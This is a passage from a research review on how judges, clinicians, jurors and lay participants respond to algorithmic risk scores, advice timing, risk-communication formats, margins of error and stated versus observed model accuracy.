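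Harsh advice had slightly more effect per disagreement than lenient advice. When the program predicted a new crime, a net 80 of the 309 disagreements disappeared (26%), compared with 210 of 1,149 (18%) when it predicted no new crime. The researchers concluded that lenient advice had more effect, because 260 changes were to "will not reoffend" and only 130 were the other way. But participants had started out predicting many more new crimes than the program did, so they had more occasions to become lenient.

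Participants changed more answers when they were paid to agree with the program, but not when they were paid for correct predictions. Paying for agreement roughly doubled the share of answers they changed, from 7.6% to about 14% or 15%, depending on the payment scheme. Accuracy reached 64.5% in the group with the larger penalty for wrongly departing from the advice. Each of these groups had only 20 people, so that gain may be due to chance.

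An index of 57% and a switch fraction of 23% could both be right, because the experiments differed in nearly every relevant way.

| | Vaccaro and Waldo | Grgić-Hlača and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Score from 0 to 10 | Yes-or-no prediction |
| Timing | With the profile, before any answer | After a first answer |
| Stated accuracy | None | 68% |
| Response measured | Risk rating | Yes-or-no prediction |

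The type of response may explain much of the gap. A risk rating can shift a lot without changing a yes-or-no answer, just as the court's warnings changed people's risk estimates but not their bail decisions.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues offer another explanation, that participants read the stated accuracy of 68% as a hint not to take the advice seriously. Every participant saw the figure, so their data can't show whether it mattered. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača later varied the information about accuracy, it made essentially no difference to bail decisions. The remaining explanation is timing, which other researchers have tested directly.

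### Seeing the advice before or after the case

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants secretly decide whether to split a prize or try to steal it. Nearly all promise to split, but 46% steal. Viewers who predicted a contestant's choice from a clip were right 53.5% of the time. An algorithm that used contestants' facial expressions, speech, age and sex, and the size of the prize, was right 65.6% of the time.

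In the main experiment, about 600 people watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that a given contestant would steal. Two groups saw flags on four of the clips, marking contestants whom the algorithm rated very likely or very unlikely to steal. Three of the four flags were right, but the researchers did not tell participants this. One group saw each flag before the clip, and the other saw it after the clip but before giving an estimate. A control group saw no flags.

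| | No flags | Flag after the clip | Flag before the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very unlikely" clips | 37.4% | 36.3% | 26.7% |
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely" clips | 43.7% | 52.5% | 64.7% |
| Difference | 6 points | 16 points | 38 points |
| Correct guesses, "very likely" clips | 40.7% | 46.9% | 60.9% |

Both groups that saw the flag had the same information by the time they answered, but the group that saw it before the clip responded to it more than twice as strongly. Only that group became significantly more accurate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy think that people who see the flag first look for evidence to support it, whereas people who see the clip first compare the flag with a view they already hold. Participants' own accounts fit this explanation, as 71% of those who saw the flag first reported trusting the algorithm or combining it with their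 own judgement, against 35% of those who saw the clip first. People who saw the flag first did not watch the clip for less time, so they were probably not just saving effort.

At the end, participants estimated how many out of ten such flags would be right, and both groups said about six. The order had changed how much they followed the flags, but not how accurate they thought the flags were. Participants who thought the flags more accurate followed them more, and this link was about equally strong in either order. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that telling participants the true accuracy would have made both groups rely on the flags more and left most of the gap between the groups.

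Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also sorted 13 earlier studies by when the advice was given. It had an effect in all nine studies where it came first and in none of the four where it came afterwards. This pattern looks suspiciously neat, given how they classified some of the results. They counted faster coding of medical charts as an effect, but counted the Virginia sentencing study as showing none, even though judges did respond to the tool while average sentences stayed the same.

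If seeing advice first makes people follow it, judging the case first might protect them from wrong advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024). Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an invented AI system's assessment, which in the last case always contradicted the evidence. Half gave their own judgement before seeing the assessment. The others had to confirm or modify the assessment before giving their own judgement.

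In the case where the system was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the system's answer. But this compares people who had not yet seen the bad advice with people who had. When the judge-first group then saw the assessment and could confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. That difference is not statistically significant. With so few people, the result is compatible with judging first slightly lowering accuracy or raising it by more than 20 points.

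Only 10 of the 74 participants who had judged first adopted the system's wrong answer, while 32 chose "medium". Those 32 had apparently compromised between the evidence and the system's answer, which looks very much like anchoring.

A larger experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100, gave much the same result. Wrong advice moved people's judgements about 10 points towards it. After both groups had seen the wrong assessments, 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three affected cases, against 29.5% of the others. Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which judging first helped. Green and Chen studied predictions of pretrial risk and found that people who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate group. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose food with fewer carbohydrates and found that those who decided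 first were less likely to follow wrong advice.

The order of presentation seems to affect how far people follow a tool more than a caveat does. In the game-show experiment, changing the order more than doubled viewers' response to the flags, while the Wisconsin warnings left bail decisions unchanged. The comparison is rough because none of these experiments varied both the order and the caveat. Stronger influence helped the game-show viewers because the flags were much more accurate than the viewers, but it is not always an improvement. A court whose judges are better than its tool should probably show them the score last, although Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong score can do harm even then.

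### What working judges do with scores

Real judges respond to a tool's recommendations but often overrule them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before the 62 judges mentioned earlier, in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes. The report contains a recommendation to release or detain, two risk scores from 1 to 6, and the facts behind them. The release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes from release to detain. The score for new crimes also rises from 5 to 6 at that point, so the drop can't be attributed to the recommendation alone. Judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

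Most of these overrides led to worse outcomes. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that a judge's strictness or leniency would not skew the comparison. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The lay people in the bail experiment also changed their answers no better than at random.

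Other numbers and events can also influence judges. After a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the less accurate judges in this city detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an older study in which judges setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Scores may have less effect in court partly because judges have many other cues, whereas participants in experiments have a few facts and a score. The review also reports a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, by Viljoen and colleagues, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced risk tools, although more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

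Judges in Pennsylvania hardly looked at a risk tool that the state introduced in 2020 to help them find candidates for alternative sentences. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges. Only two said they consulted the tool regularly, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected what they did. Some did not know where on the form to find it. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. The state sentencing commission's data are consistent with the interviews, since judges did not change how often they ordered the background reports that the tool was supposed to prompt.

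After years of public objections, the commission had removed the risk score from the form, so the judges had no number to anchor on. They saw only a small box that reads "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk defendants and "NA" for everyone else. The tool could only suggest ordering a report, and none of the judges wanted to change how they decided that. Distrust of algorithms was not the main reason for their indifference, since several liked other risk tools and most wanted more data. Self-reports are weak evidence about influence, and only 17% of the judges whom Pruss approached agreed to take part. But those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than most, which makes their indifference more convincing.

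By contrast, officials who use RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, see its assessment first and then confirm or modify it. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Of the prisoners it classes as high risk, 18% reoffend, but officials do not see this figure when they use the tool. The low rate of disagreement may be due to anchoring, but it could also be because officials help to choose the information that goes into the assessment and need a second person's approval to change the result.

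None of the experiments or field studies described in this section compared people who had an accuracy figure with people who did not. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave everyone the same figure. Agudo and colleagues and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy withheld it because people who use such systems outside the laboratory rarely have it. The nearest thing to such a comparison in the field is a remark by one Pennsylvania judge. She knew that outside auditors had found the tool's high-risk category less accurate than its low-risk one, and she worried that this could be unfair to minorities. The auditors had recommended dropping the high-risk category, but the commission kept it and raised the cutoff. The form uses the same two words for both categories, so even a judge who knows about the difference in accuracy can't tell from the form which category applies to the defendant.

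## Percentages, frequencies and margins of error in reports on violence risk

People in the bail experiments saw only a score or prediction. A hospital deciding whether to discharge a psychiatric patient, or a court deciding whether to confine one, often gets a written report in which a psychologist or psychiatrist describes the person's risk of violence. The clinician has to choose how to express the risk, for example as a percentage or a frequency, and whether to include a margin of error. Psychologists have run a series of experiments on how to express the risk. Whether to include a margin of error has caused a long argument about statistics, but neither side tested how a margin of error affects readers' decisions.

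### Ways to report the same risk

The examples below come from Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders*, except for the frequency, which restates the percentage.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Category | High risk |
| Percentage | A 46% chance of violent reoffending after five years |
| Frequency | Of every 100 people like him, 46 reoffend violently within five years |
| Comparison with other offenders | In the top 19% of offenders, or 2.3 times more likely to reoffend than the typical one |

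The percentage and the frequency contain the same information, and the other formats contain less. With a category, a reader has to guess how high "high" is, and the same man may be "moderate" on one tool and "high" on another. A comparison with the typical offender is not much use without the typical offender's rate of reoffending. If that rate is 20%, a man with 2.3 times the typical risk has a 46% chance of reoffending, but if it is 3%, his chance is about 7%.

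The law rarely specifies how much risk is enough to confine someone. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (Slovic and Monahan, 1995) quotes American statutes and model rules that refer to "dangerous" people, a "likelihood" of serious harm, or a "substantial risk", without giving a number. In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, researchers asked 26 judges for a number. As a group, the judges set the threshold for short-term commitment to hospital at a 26% chance of violence, but their individual answers varied greatly.

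That threshold implies a value for *c*, the number of needless confinements that are as bad as one release that ends in violence. A judge should confine a person whose chance of violence is *p* when *p* × *c* is greater than 1 − *p*, so at a threshold of 26%, *c* is 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8. Risks of 20% and 30% are close enough to the threshold that a small change in how a reader sees them could change the decision.

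### A 20% chance, or 20 patients out of 100

In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) reported a series of studies with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. These included a postal survey of all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, of whom 409 (28%) replied.

In the best-known experiment, clinicians read about Mr James Jones, who had spent several weeks in an acute psychiatric unit. A psychologist whose opinion they respected had assessed him. The clinicians then said whether, as a supervisor, they would recommend discharging him. Peters (2020), in *Affect and Deliberation*, gives the wording of the two versions and the results.

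| The psychologist's conclusion (shortened) | Clinicians who would not discharge him |
|---|---|
| Patients similar to Mr Jones have a 20% probability of committing an act of violence | 21.3% |
| Of every 100 patients similar to Mr Jones, 20 will commit an act of violence | 40.6% |

So for about one clinician in five, the decision depended on the wording. The clinicians were experts in this kind of judgement, and converting one version into the other takes only simple arithmetic.

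The researchers think the frequency makes people picture violent patients. In a version with a 10% risk, people who read the percentage wrote comments such as "Very few people are violent", while those who read the frequency wrote "He could be the 1 out of 10" or imagined the patient attacking someone. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, compare this with an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean. Many preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10, although they knew the odds were worse, because they focused on the red beans and neglected the rest of the bowl. Public Safety Canada gives a similar example: most people consider a risk of 1,286 in 10,000 worse than one of 24.14 in 100, although the second risk is nearly twice as high.

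The experiment can't show whether frequencies make people overreact or percentages make violence seem too abstract. Mr Jones is invented, so there is no correct decision about him. Clinicians with a fixed threshold should have given the same answer to both versions, so at least one version led some of them to depart from their own threshold.

The format also affects the people who write the reports. When Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians to estimate a patient's risk, the clinicians gave lower estimates if the response scale had more options for small probabilities, even after instruction in how to make such judgements. Their estimates were also lower on average when given as frequencies rather than probabilities. Yet for the same likelihood, they considered the patient more dangerous if the figure was a frequency. The two effects may partly cancel out, since a report writer who thinks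 in frequencies will give a lower figure and the reader will take it more seriously.

The effect on decisions has not been found in every setting. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating violence risk*, surveyed 226 clinical psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Frequencies and a vivid description of the violence each made them more cautious, but only if they worked in forensic facilities. Perhaps people who work with violent patients have more vivid images to draw on, although a result found in only one part of a sample deserves some suspicion.

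A thesis on civil commitment, also called *Communicating violence risk*, tested 403 American judges. Each read one of ten case descriptions, combining five kinds of risk message with two levels of risk. The judges thought a category had more value as evidence than a percentage or a frequency, but none of the three led to stricter rulings than the others. With about 80 judges per kind of message, the study had a good chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one among Slovic's clinicians, but could easily have missed a gap half that size. Only 18% of the judges invited took part.

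The framing of a percentage can also affect decisions. Scurich and John (2011), in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, described the same risk as either a 26% probability of violence or a 74% probability of no violence. People generally chose to commit the patient in the first case and release him in the second. The 26% figure matches the threshold set by the 26 judges, which may be a coincidence. In theory, framing could have the same effect on how people judge a tool's accuracy, which a developer can report as 80% correct or 20% wrong.

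### Jurors, labels and statistics

In some American states, juries decide whether to confine a sexual offender after his prison sentence ends, and they often hear his score on the Static-99R, a short checklist that estimates the risk of sexual reoffending. Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) presented prospective jurors with a high or low score, expressed as a category, a comparison with other offenders, or the reoffending rate of people with that score. The format changed how much the level of the score affected perceived risk. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, lay people seemed more receptive to a label than to statistics.

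Lehmann, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message*, ran an adapted version of the experiment with 166 people, using updated reoffending rates. Participants' perceptions of risk depended on the offender's risk level and on their own personalities.

These results concern perceived risk, but Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, found something similar for verdicts. Participants decided to confine a higher-risk sexual offender more often than a lower-risk one only when the risk was given as a category. When it was given as a probability, their decisions did not reliably differ between the two.

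People attach very high numbers to risk labels. Batastini and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, asked 155 people who had served on criminal juries about a hypothetical defendant. Participants who heard only that he was a "medium risk", or only what treatment and supervision he needed, greatly overestimated his chance of violence. Among those who heard numbers, visual aids and examples using base rates made no difference. Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, in *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard*, found that lay people put a defendant's risk at about 40% to 62% when the expert's figures were 17% and 31%.

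But these misjudgements may not affect what happens to the defendant. According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, the former jurors' decisions about sentencing and release did not differ between formats, even though some had badly overestimated the risk. The Wisconsin warnings likewise changed risk estimates but not bail decisions.

| Study | Readers | Effect on perceived risk | Effect on decisions |
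|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic and colleagues | Forensic clinicians | Higher with a frequency than a percentage | 41% refused discharge with a frequency, 21% with a percentage |
| Monahan and colleagues | 226 psychologists | Not reported here | More caution with a frequency, only in forensic facilities |
| *Communicating violence risk* (thesis) | 403 judges | Not reported here | No difference between category, percentage and frequency |
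| Batastini and colleagues | 155 former jurors | Much too high without a number | No difference |
| Krauss and colleagues | Participants deciding on confinement | Not reported here | Higher risk led to more confinement only with a category |

People may also judge an assessment by whether it supports the decision they favour. Scurich and Krauss (2013) reported in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions* that mock jurors who voted to confine a man found the assessment highly acceptable if it rated him high risk and much less acceptable if it rated him low risk, although the substance was identical. The result could also mean that jurors who happened to find a high-risk assessment convincing voted to confine him because of it, but on either explanation a juror's opinion of an assessment is a poor guide to its quality.

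The format can matter, which is a concern because experts in these cases usually work for one side. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that they reported scores differently depending on which side usually hired them. Most gave at least one reoffending rate, but they agreed on little else.

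### An interval from 3% to 91%

Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that a percentage in a report on violence risk is almost worthless without a margin of error, and that the margin for an individual is enormous.

Hart and his co-authors reanalysed the data from which researchers had built two tools, the original Static-99 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a 12-item checklist developed on patients released from a maximum-security hospital in Ontario. The VRAG sorts people into nine categories. In the fifth, 35% of 116 people committed a new violent offence within ten years. Hart's team calculated a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for an individual member of it. For both tools, the individual intervals were about 85 percentage points wide on average. The team concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

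A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. Hart and his co-authors calculated theirs with a method that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. A close approximation starts by adding two reoffenders and two non-reoffenders to the sample. The interval is then *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the new proportion of reoffenders and *n* is the new total. For the individual interval, Hart and his co-authors kept the rate of 35% but set the sample size to 1.

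| | Group | "Individual" |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 116 | 1 |
| Reoffenders | 41 | 0.35 |
| After adding two of each | 43 of 120 | 2.35 of 5 |
| New proportion | 35.8% | 47.0% |
| Margin | ± 8.6 points | ± 43.7 points |
| Interval | 27% to 44% | 3% to 91% |

The last column looks odd because four of the five people in it are ones the recipe added. With no real people at all, the recipe gives 2 out of 4 and an interval from 1% to 99%. The individual interval is barely different from that, and it is nearly the same for everyone. People in a VRAG category with an 8% reoffending rate get an interval from 0% to 82%, and those in a category with a 76% rate get one from 12% to 99%.

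Mossman and Sellke objected in the same year that the formula is meaningless when *n* is replaced by 1. Wilson's method measures how precisely the rate in a population can be estimated from a sample. An estimate from a sample of one would be very imprecise, but the estimate of 35% did not come from a sample of one. Hart, Michie and Cooke conceded in their *Authors' reply* (2007) that their procedure was makeshift. They blamed the tools' developers, whose statistical methods, they said, had left no proper way to calculate a margin of error for an individual.

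Cooke and Michie tried again in 2009 with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They began with an analogy to body weight. If a model predicts from a man's height that he weighs 80 kg, his actual weight may be anywhere from 60 to 100 kg, and it is useful to know that range. When they applied the same reasoning to reoffending, the range ran from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

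### One person either reoffends or does not

Hanson and Howard replied in 2010 that this range was almost inevitable. Unlike weight, the outcome here has only two possible values, 1 if a man reoffends and 0 if he doesn't. A range meant to contain his outcome 95% of the time therefore has to include both values whenever his chance of reoffending is between 5% and 95%.

A made-up example shows the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Researchers follow people with a certain score, and 35% of them reoffend. They then assess one more person with that score.

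| People followed | Reoffenders | 95% interval for the group's rate | Possible outcomes for the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 26% to 45% | Reoffends or does not |
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 34% to 36% | Reoffends or does not |

With a hundred times as many people, the researchers know the group's rate far more precisely, but they are no better at predicting what the next person will do. Even if they knew the rate was exactly 35% and predicted that nobody with this score would reoffend, they would be wrong for 35 people in every 100.

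The individual interval therefore can't distinguish a good tool from a bad one. Hanson and Howard imagine a test that sorts all offenders into two groups, one with a 94% chance of reoffending and the other with a 6% chance. Such a test would transform the work of prisons and courts, yet the interval for every individual in both groups would run from 0 to 1. The interval would also run from 0 to 1 for someone an experienced clinician calls "low risk" without giving a number, unless "low" means below 5%. A judge who rejected the checklist because of its individual interval would have to reject the clinician's opinion and her own for the same reason.

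The group's interval matters less to her for a single decision than one might think. If the true rate is equally likely to be 27% or 44%, the harm she should expect from releasing the person is the same as if she knew the rate was 35.5%. Both *p* × *c* and 1 − *p* are linear in *p*, so only the average rate affects the comparison between them. The width of the interval would matter if she could postpone the decision and get more evidence, or if the law required her to be nearly certain that the risk was above some level.

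### What remains of the criticism

Part of the original argument still holds despite these objections. The VRAG's group intervals spanned 13 to 30 percentage points, which is wide for a tool that may help to decide whether someone is locked up. The intervals were widest in the extreme categories. All nine people in the top category reoffended, but the interval for that group extends down to 70%.

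Hart and his co-authors went too far, though, when they took overlapping intervals to mean that categories did not differ significantly, and so reduced the VRAG's nine categories to three distinct ones. They grouped the fifth and seventh categories together because the interval for the fifth ends at 44%, where the interval for the seventh begins. But two intervals can touch or overlap slightly even when the difference between the groups is statistically clear. In the fifth category, 35% of 116 people reoffended, compared with 55% of 74 in the seventh, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

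A narrow margin of error can also mislead. Hanson and Howard describe a bin of coins from two faulty machines, one whose coins land heads 60% of the time and one whose coins land heads 40%. Someone who flips 10,000 coins from the bin will get about 50% heads, with a margin of error of one percentage point, although no coin in the bin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Likewise, a category with a 35% reoffending rate may include some people whose risk is 20% and others whose risk is 50%. If the file contains a fact that separates the two groups and the tool doesn't use it, the judge has a good reason to depart from 35%, however many people the researchers followed.

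The rate may also be wrong for the place where the court sits. Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022), in *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, tested the VRAG's successor on people in Alberta found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. The tool ranked them well by risk but substantially overestimated how many would be violent. A confidence interval from the original sample could not have revealed this, because it covers only chance variation in sampling from one population. A sentence about the overestimate would be more useful to a judge in Alberta than any margin of error.

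Hanson and Howard recommend that report writers give the reoffending rate for people similar to the person assessed, with the interval for that group, and add that this person's risk may be higher or lower because of factors the tool does not measure. Writers should separately say how credible the tool is for this case. That depends on how well it separates reoffenders from others, whether its rates hold up in different samples, and whether it leaves out anything important.

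*Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026) makes a similar case about FoVOx2, a tool for forensic psychiatric patients, and reports AUCs of 0.77. It favours giving individual probabilities over relying mainly on low, medium and high categories, which it argues hide real differences in risk. It also favours presenting those probabilities with measures of how well the tool ranks people and how well its probabilities match actual rates.

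That is statistically sound, but the jurors in the format experiments responded to labels and tended to ignore probabilities, so the sensible compromise is to give both. Public Safety Canada reports that the most accurate communications expressed the risk in several ways, such as a category with a percentage and a graph. *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers* (Hilton, Harris and colleagues, 2005), a study of 60 forensic clinicians, found that adding a summary statement of the likelihood of violent reoffending improved communication.

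The format experiments varied how readers learned about one person's risk, not whether they learned how accurate the tool was, so they don't show whether a court would also benefit from the AUC. A judge who reads "AUC 0.77" next to "35% risk of violence" could easily think the 35% has a 77% chance of being right.

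## Stated accuracy against accuracy seen in use

A court that reads a report on one patient has to take the tool's stated accuracy on trust, but people who use a tool every day also learn something about how accurate it is in practice. Yin and colleagues ran three experiments to find out how much stated and observed accuracy each matter.

### One set of predictions, five descriptions

For each of 40 real speed dates, participants read about one of the two people, including that person's age, field of study, priorities in a partner and ratings of the other person. They predicted whether that person wanted a second meeting, then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer.

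The first experiment had 1,994 participants in the United States. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy. The rest read that it had been right about 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large data set, and saw a reminder of that figure with every prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone. Yin and colleagues could do this without lying because they had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 held-out cases and made identical predictions for the 40 dates.

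Average final agreement with the model ranged from 73% to 89% of dates across the groups. When participants had first disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 20% to 60% of the time on average. People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people told 60%, 70% or nothing. Differences between the 90% and 95% groups, or among the other three, were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. So a stated accuracy of 70%, about what COMPAS and similar tools achieve, had much the same effect as no figure. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer also made no detectable difference.

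Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switch fractions and 3.6% of the variation in agreement fractions. With nearly 2,000 participants, these effects are far too large to be chance, but people who read the same figure still differed from one another much more than the groups did.

### When it pays to switch

How someone should respond to these figures depends on how accurate she is without the tool. Suppose she is right 65% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the tool's. If the tool is 90% accurate, then out of 100 cases, on average, the tool will be right and she will be wrong in 31.5 (90% of 35), and she will be right and the tool will be wrong in 6.5 (10% of 65). They will disagree in 38 cases, and the tool will be right in 83% of those.

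If the person's accuracy is *h* and the tool's is *a*, the share of disagreements in which the tool is right is *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]. The table applies this formula to the experiment's figures. Its last three columns give the person's expected number of correct decisions in 100 cases.

| Tool's accuracy | Tool right when they disagree | Never switches | Switches half the time | Always switches |
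|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 65 | 62.5 | 60 |
| 70% | 56% | 65 | 67.5 | 70 |
| 90% | 83% | 65 | 77.5 | 90 |
| 95% | 91% | 65 | 80 | 95 |

When a decision-maker disagrees with the tool, her best policy is either always to switch to its answer or never to switch. If the tool is right in more than half of the disagreements, each switch is more likely to be right than wrong, so switching every time is best. If the tool is right in 83% of disagreements, matching that rate by switching in only 83% of them would give her about 86 correct decisions, compared with 90 if she always switched.

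The tipping point comes where the tool is exactly as accurate as the person, even if their mistakes are not independent. The probation officers in the earlier example often made the same mistakes as their tool, so they disagreed with it in 35 cases, rather than the 44 expected if their mistakes were independent. Always switching to the tool's answer would still have gained them 5 correct decisions, the difference between their accuracy and the tool's.

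*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that an aid may be worse than none if it is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time. But the effect also depends on how accurate people are without the aid, which is a reason to be wary of universal cutoffs. Following a 65% accurate tool would help someone who is right 55% of the time but harm someone who is right 80% of the time.

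On average, people in the experiment fell between never switching to the model's prediction and always switching. That does not prove that anyone responded badly, because the average can fall in between even if each person either always or never switched. About four in ten of the roughly 400 people who read that the model was 60% accurate did better than 60% on the first 20 dates without its help. If those people had never switched and the others always had, the group's switch fraction would also have been in between.

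A graded response can also make sense for one person, if she can tell her good answers from her guesses. Suppose she is 90% sure of some answers and 50% sure of others, and is right that often. She should switch to the tool's answer whenever the tool's accuracy is higher than her own chance of being right. She should therefore switch only the 50% answers if the tool is 70% accurate, but all of them if it is 95% accurate.

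The choices of people who read that the tool was 70% accurate are harder to justify. Only about one in ten of them scored above 70% on their own, so nearly all would have done better by always following a tool that accurate. Yet they followed it about as often as people who had read no accuracy figure. But they did not yet know their own scores, and people tend to overestimate their skill.

### What a score on 20 cases changed

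Halfway through, each participant saw a screen with their own score and the model's score for the first 20 dates. The model's score was 80% for everybody. The screen did not show which answers had been right.

| Variation explained by stated accuracy | Before the scores | After the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

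The stated accuracy still had an effect, but only when the figures differed widely. People who had read 60% now switched less than those who had read 90% or 95%, while people who had read 70% no longer differed significantly from either.

Agreement with the model rose in all the groups, even among people who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and might have been disappointed by the 80% they saw. Yin and colleagues concluded that participants were comparing the model's score with their own. Only 3.4% of them had scored as well as the model. Some participants had scored above the model's stated accuracy but below 80%. If they had been comparing themselves with the stated figure, they should have switched less in the second half, but they switched more, by 11 to 23 percentage points.

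On this account, it makes sense that the stated figure lost most of its influence. Someone who has just scored 60% against the model's 80% has good reason to follow the model, whether it scored 70% or 95% in testing. The form of the feedback may also have helped maintain trust, because the speed-dating participants saw only total scores, not individual mistakes. Yin and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst and others in which people who watched an algorithm make mistakes stopped trusting it, even though it outperformed them.

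In the second experiment, 757 new participants read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate, then learned that it had scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 dates. When the score was 100%, people who had read 90% still switched significantly more often than people who had read 60%, but the difference disappeared when the score was 55%.

The third experiment, with 1,042 participants, compared the effects of different observed scores. People read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100%. In the second half, everyone got the same predictions. People followed the model more when its score had been higher, whichever figure they had read. But this time the stated figure also had an effect at every level of observed accuracy, including 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

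Even twenty cases are enough to rule out some accuracy figures. The table shows how likely each score would be if the stated figure held for these dates.

| Stated accuracy | 11 or fewer right in 20 | 16 or more right | All 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | Under 0.01% | 96% | 12% |

Someone who reads that a model is 90% accurate and then sees it score 55% should conclude that the test result does not apply to these dates, and so should someone who reads 60% and then sees 20 correct predictions in a row. The stated figure should therefore have stopped mattering in both halves of the second experiment. It did when the model scored 55%, but when the model was perfect, people who had read 60% still held back from relying on it. People seem to have discarded a high stated accuracy more readily than a low one.

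Beliefs about a different kind of aid followed the same pattern. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information* (2015), Barg-Walkow and Rogers told three groups that an aid was right 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, when its true reliability was 75%. The group told 90% rated it about correctly after the first day, but the group told 60% still underrated it at the end, which in one of the two experiments was four days later. However, the three groups differed little in how they used the aid. Yin and colleagues' third experiment is also evidence against a simple rule that bad experience cancels the effect of a good stated figure.

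The speed-dating experiments did not test whether the stated accuracy figure made people's final answers more accurate. Following the model more often will usually have helped, because the model was more accurate than nearly all participants, but it would have helped just as much if the figure had been made up.

### Confidence scores beside the accuracy figure

Rechkemmer and Yin repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to every prediction. The scores were either low, from 50% to 80%, or high, from 80% to 100%. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and halfway through, participants learned that it had been right 55% or 95% of the time.

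The table gives effect sizes for the second half, from Rechkemmer and Yin's supplement. They are in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Belief that the prediction is right | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident or modest scores | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
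| Stated accuracy of 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy of 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence scores had the largest effect on how likely people thought a prediction was to be right, but they barely changed what people did. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people switch to the model's prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold, like the one in the earlier bail example. They also suspect anchoring, since participants had just read the model's stated chance of being right, say 0.85, when they gave their own estimate of that chance on the same scale.

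The stated accuracy again mattered more when the model had scored well than when it had scored badly. After it had scored 95%, people who had read that it was 90% accurate switched to its prediction more often than people who had read 60%. Reading the higher figure did not make people follow the model more when it had scored 55%.

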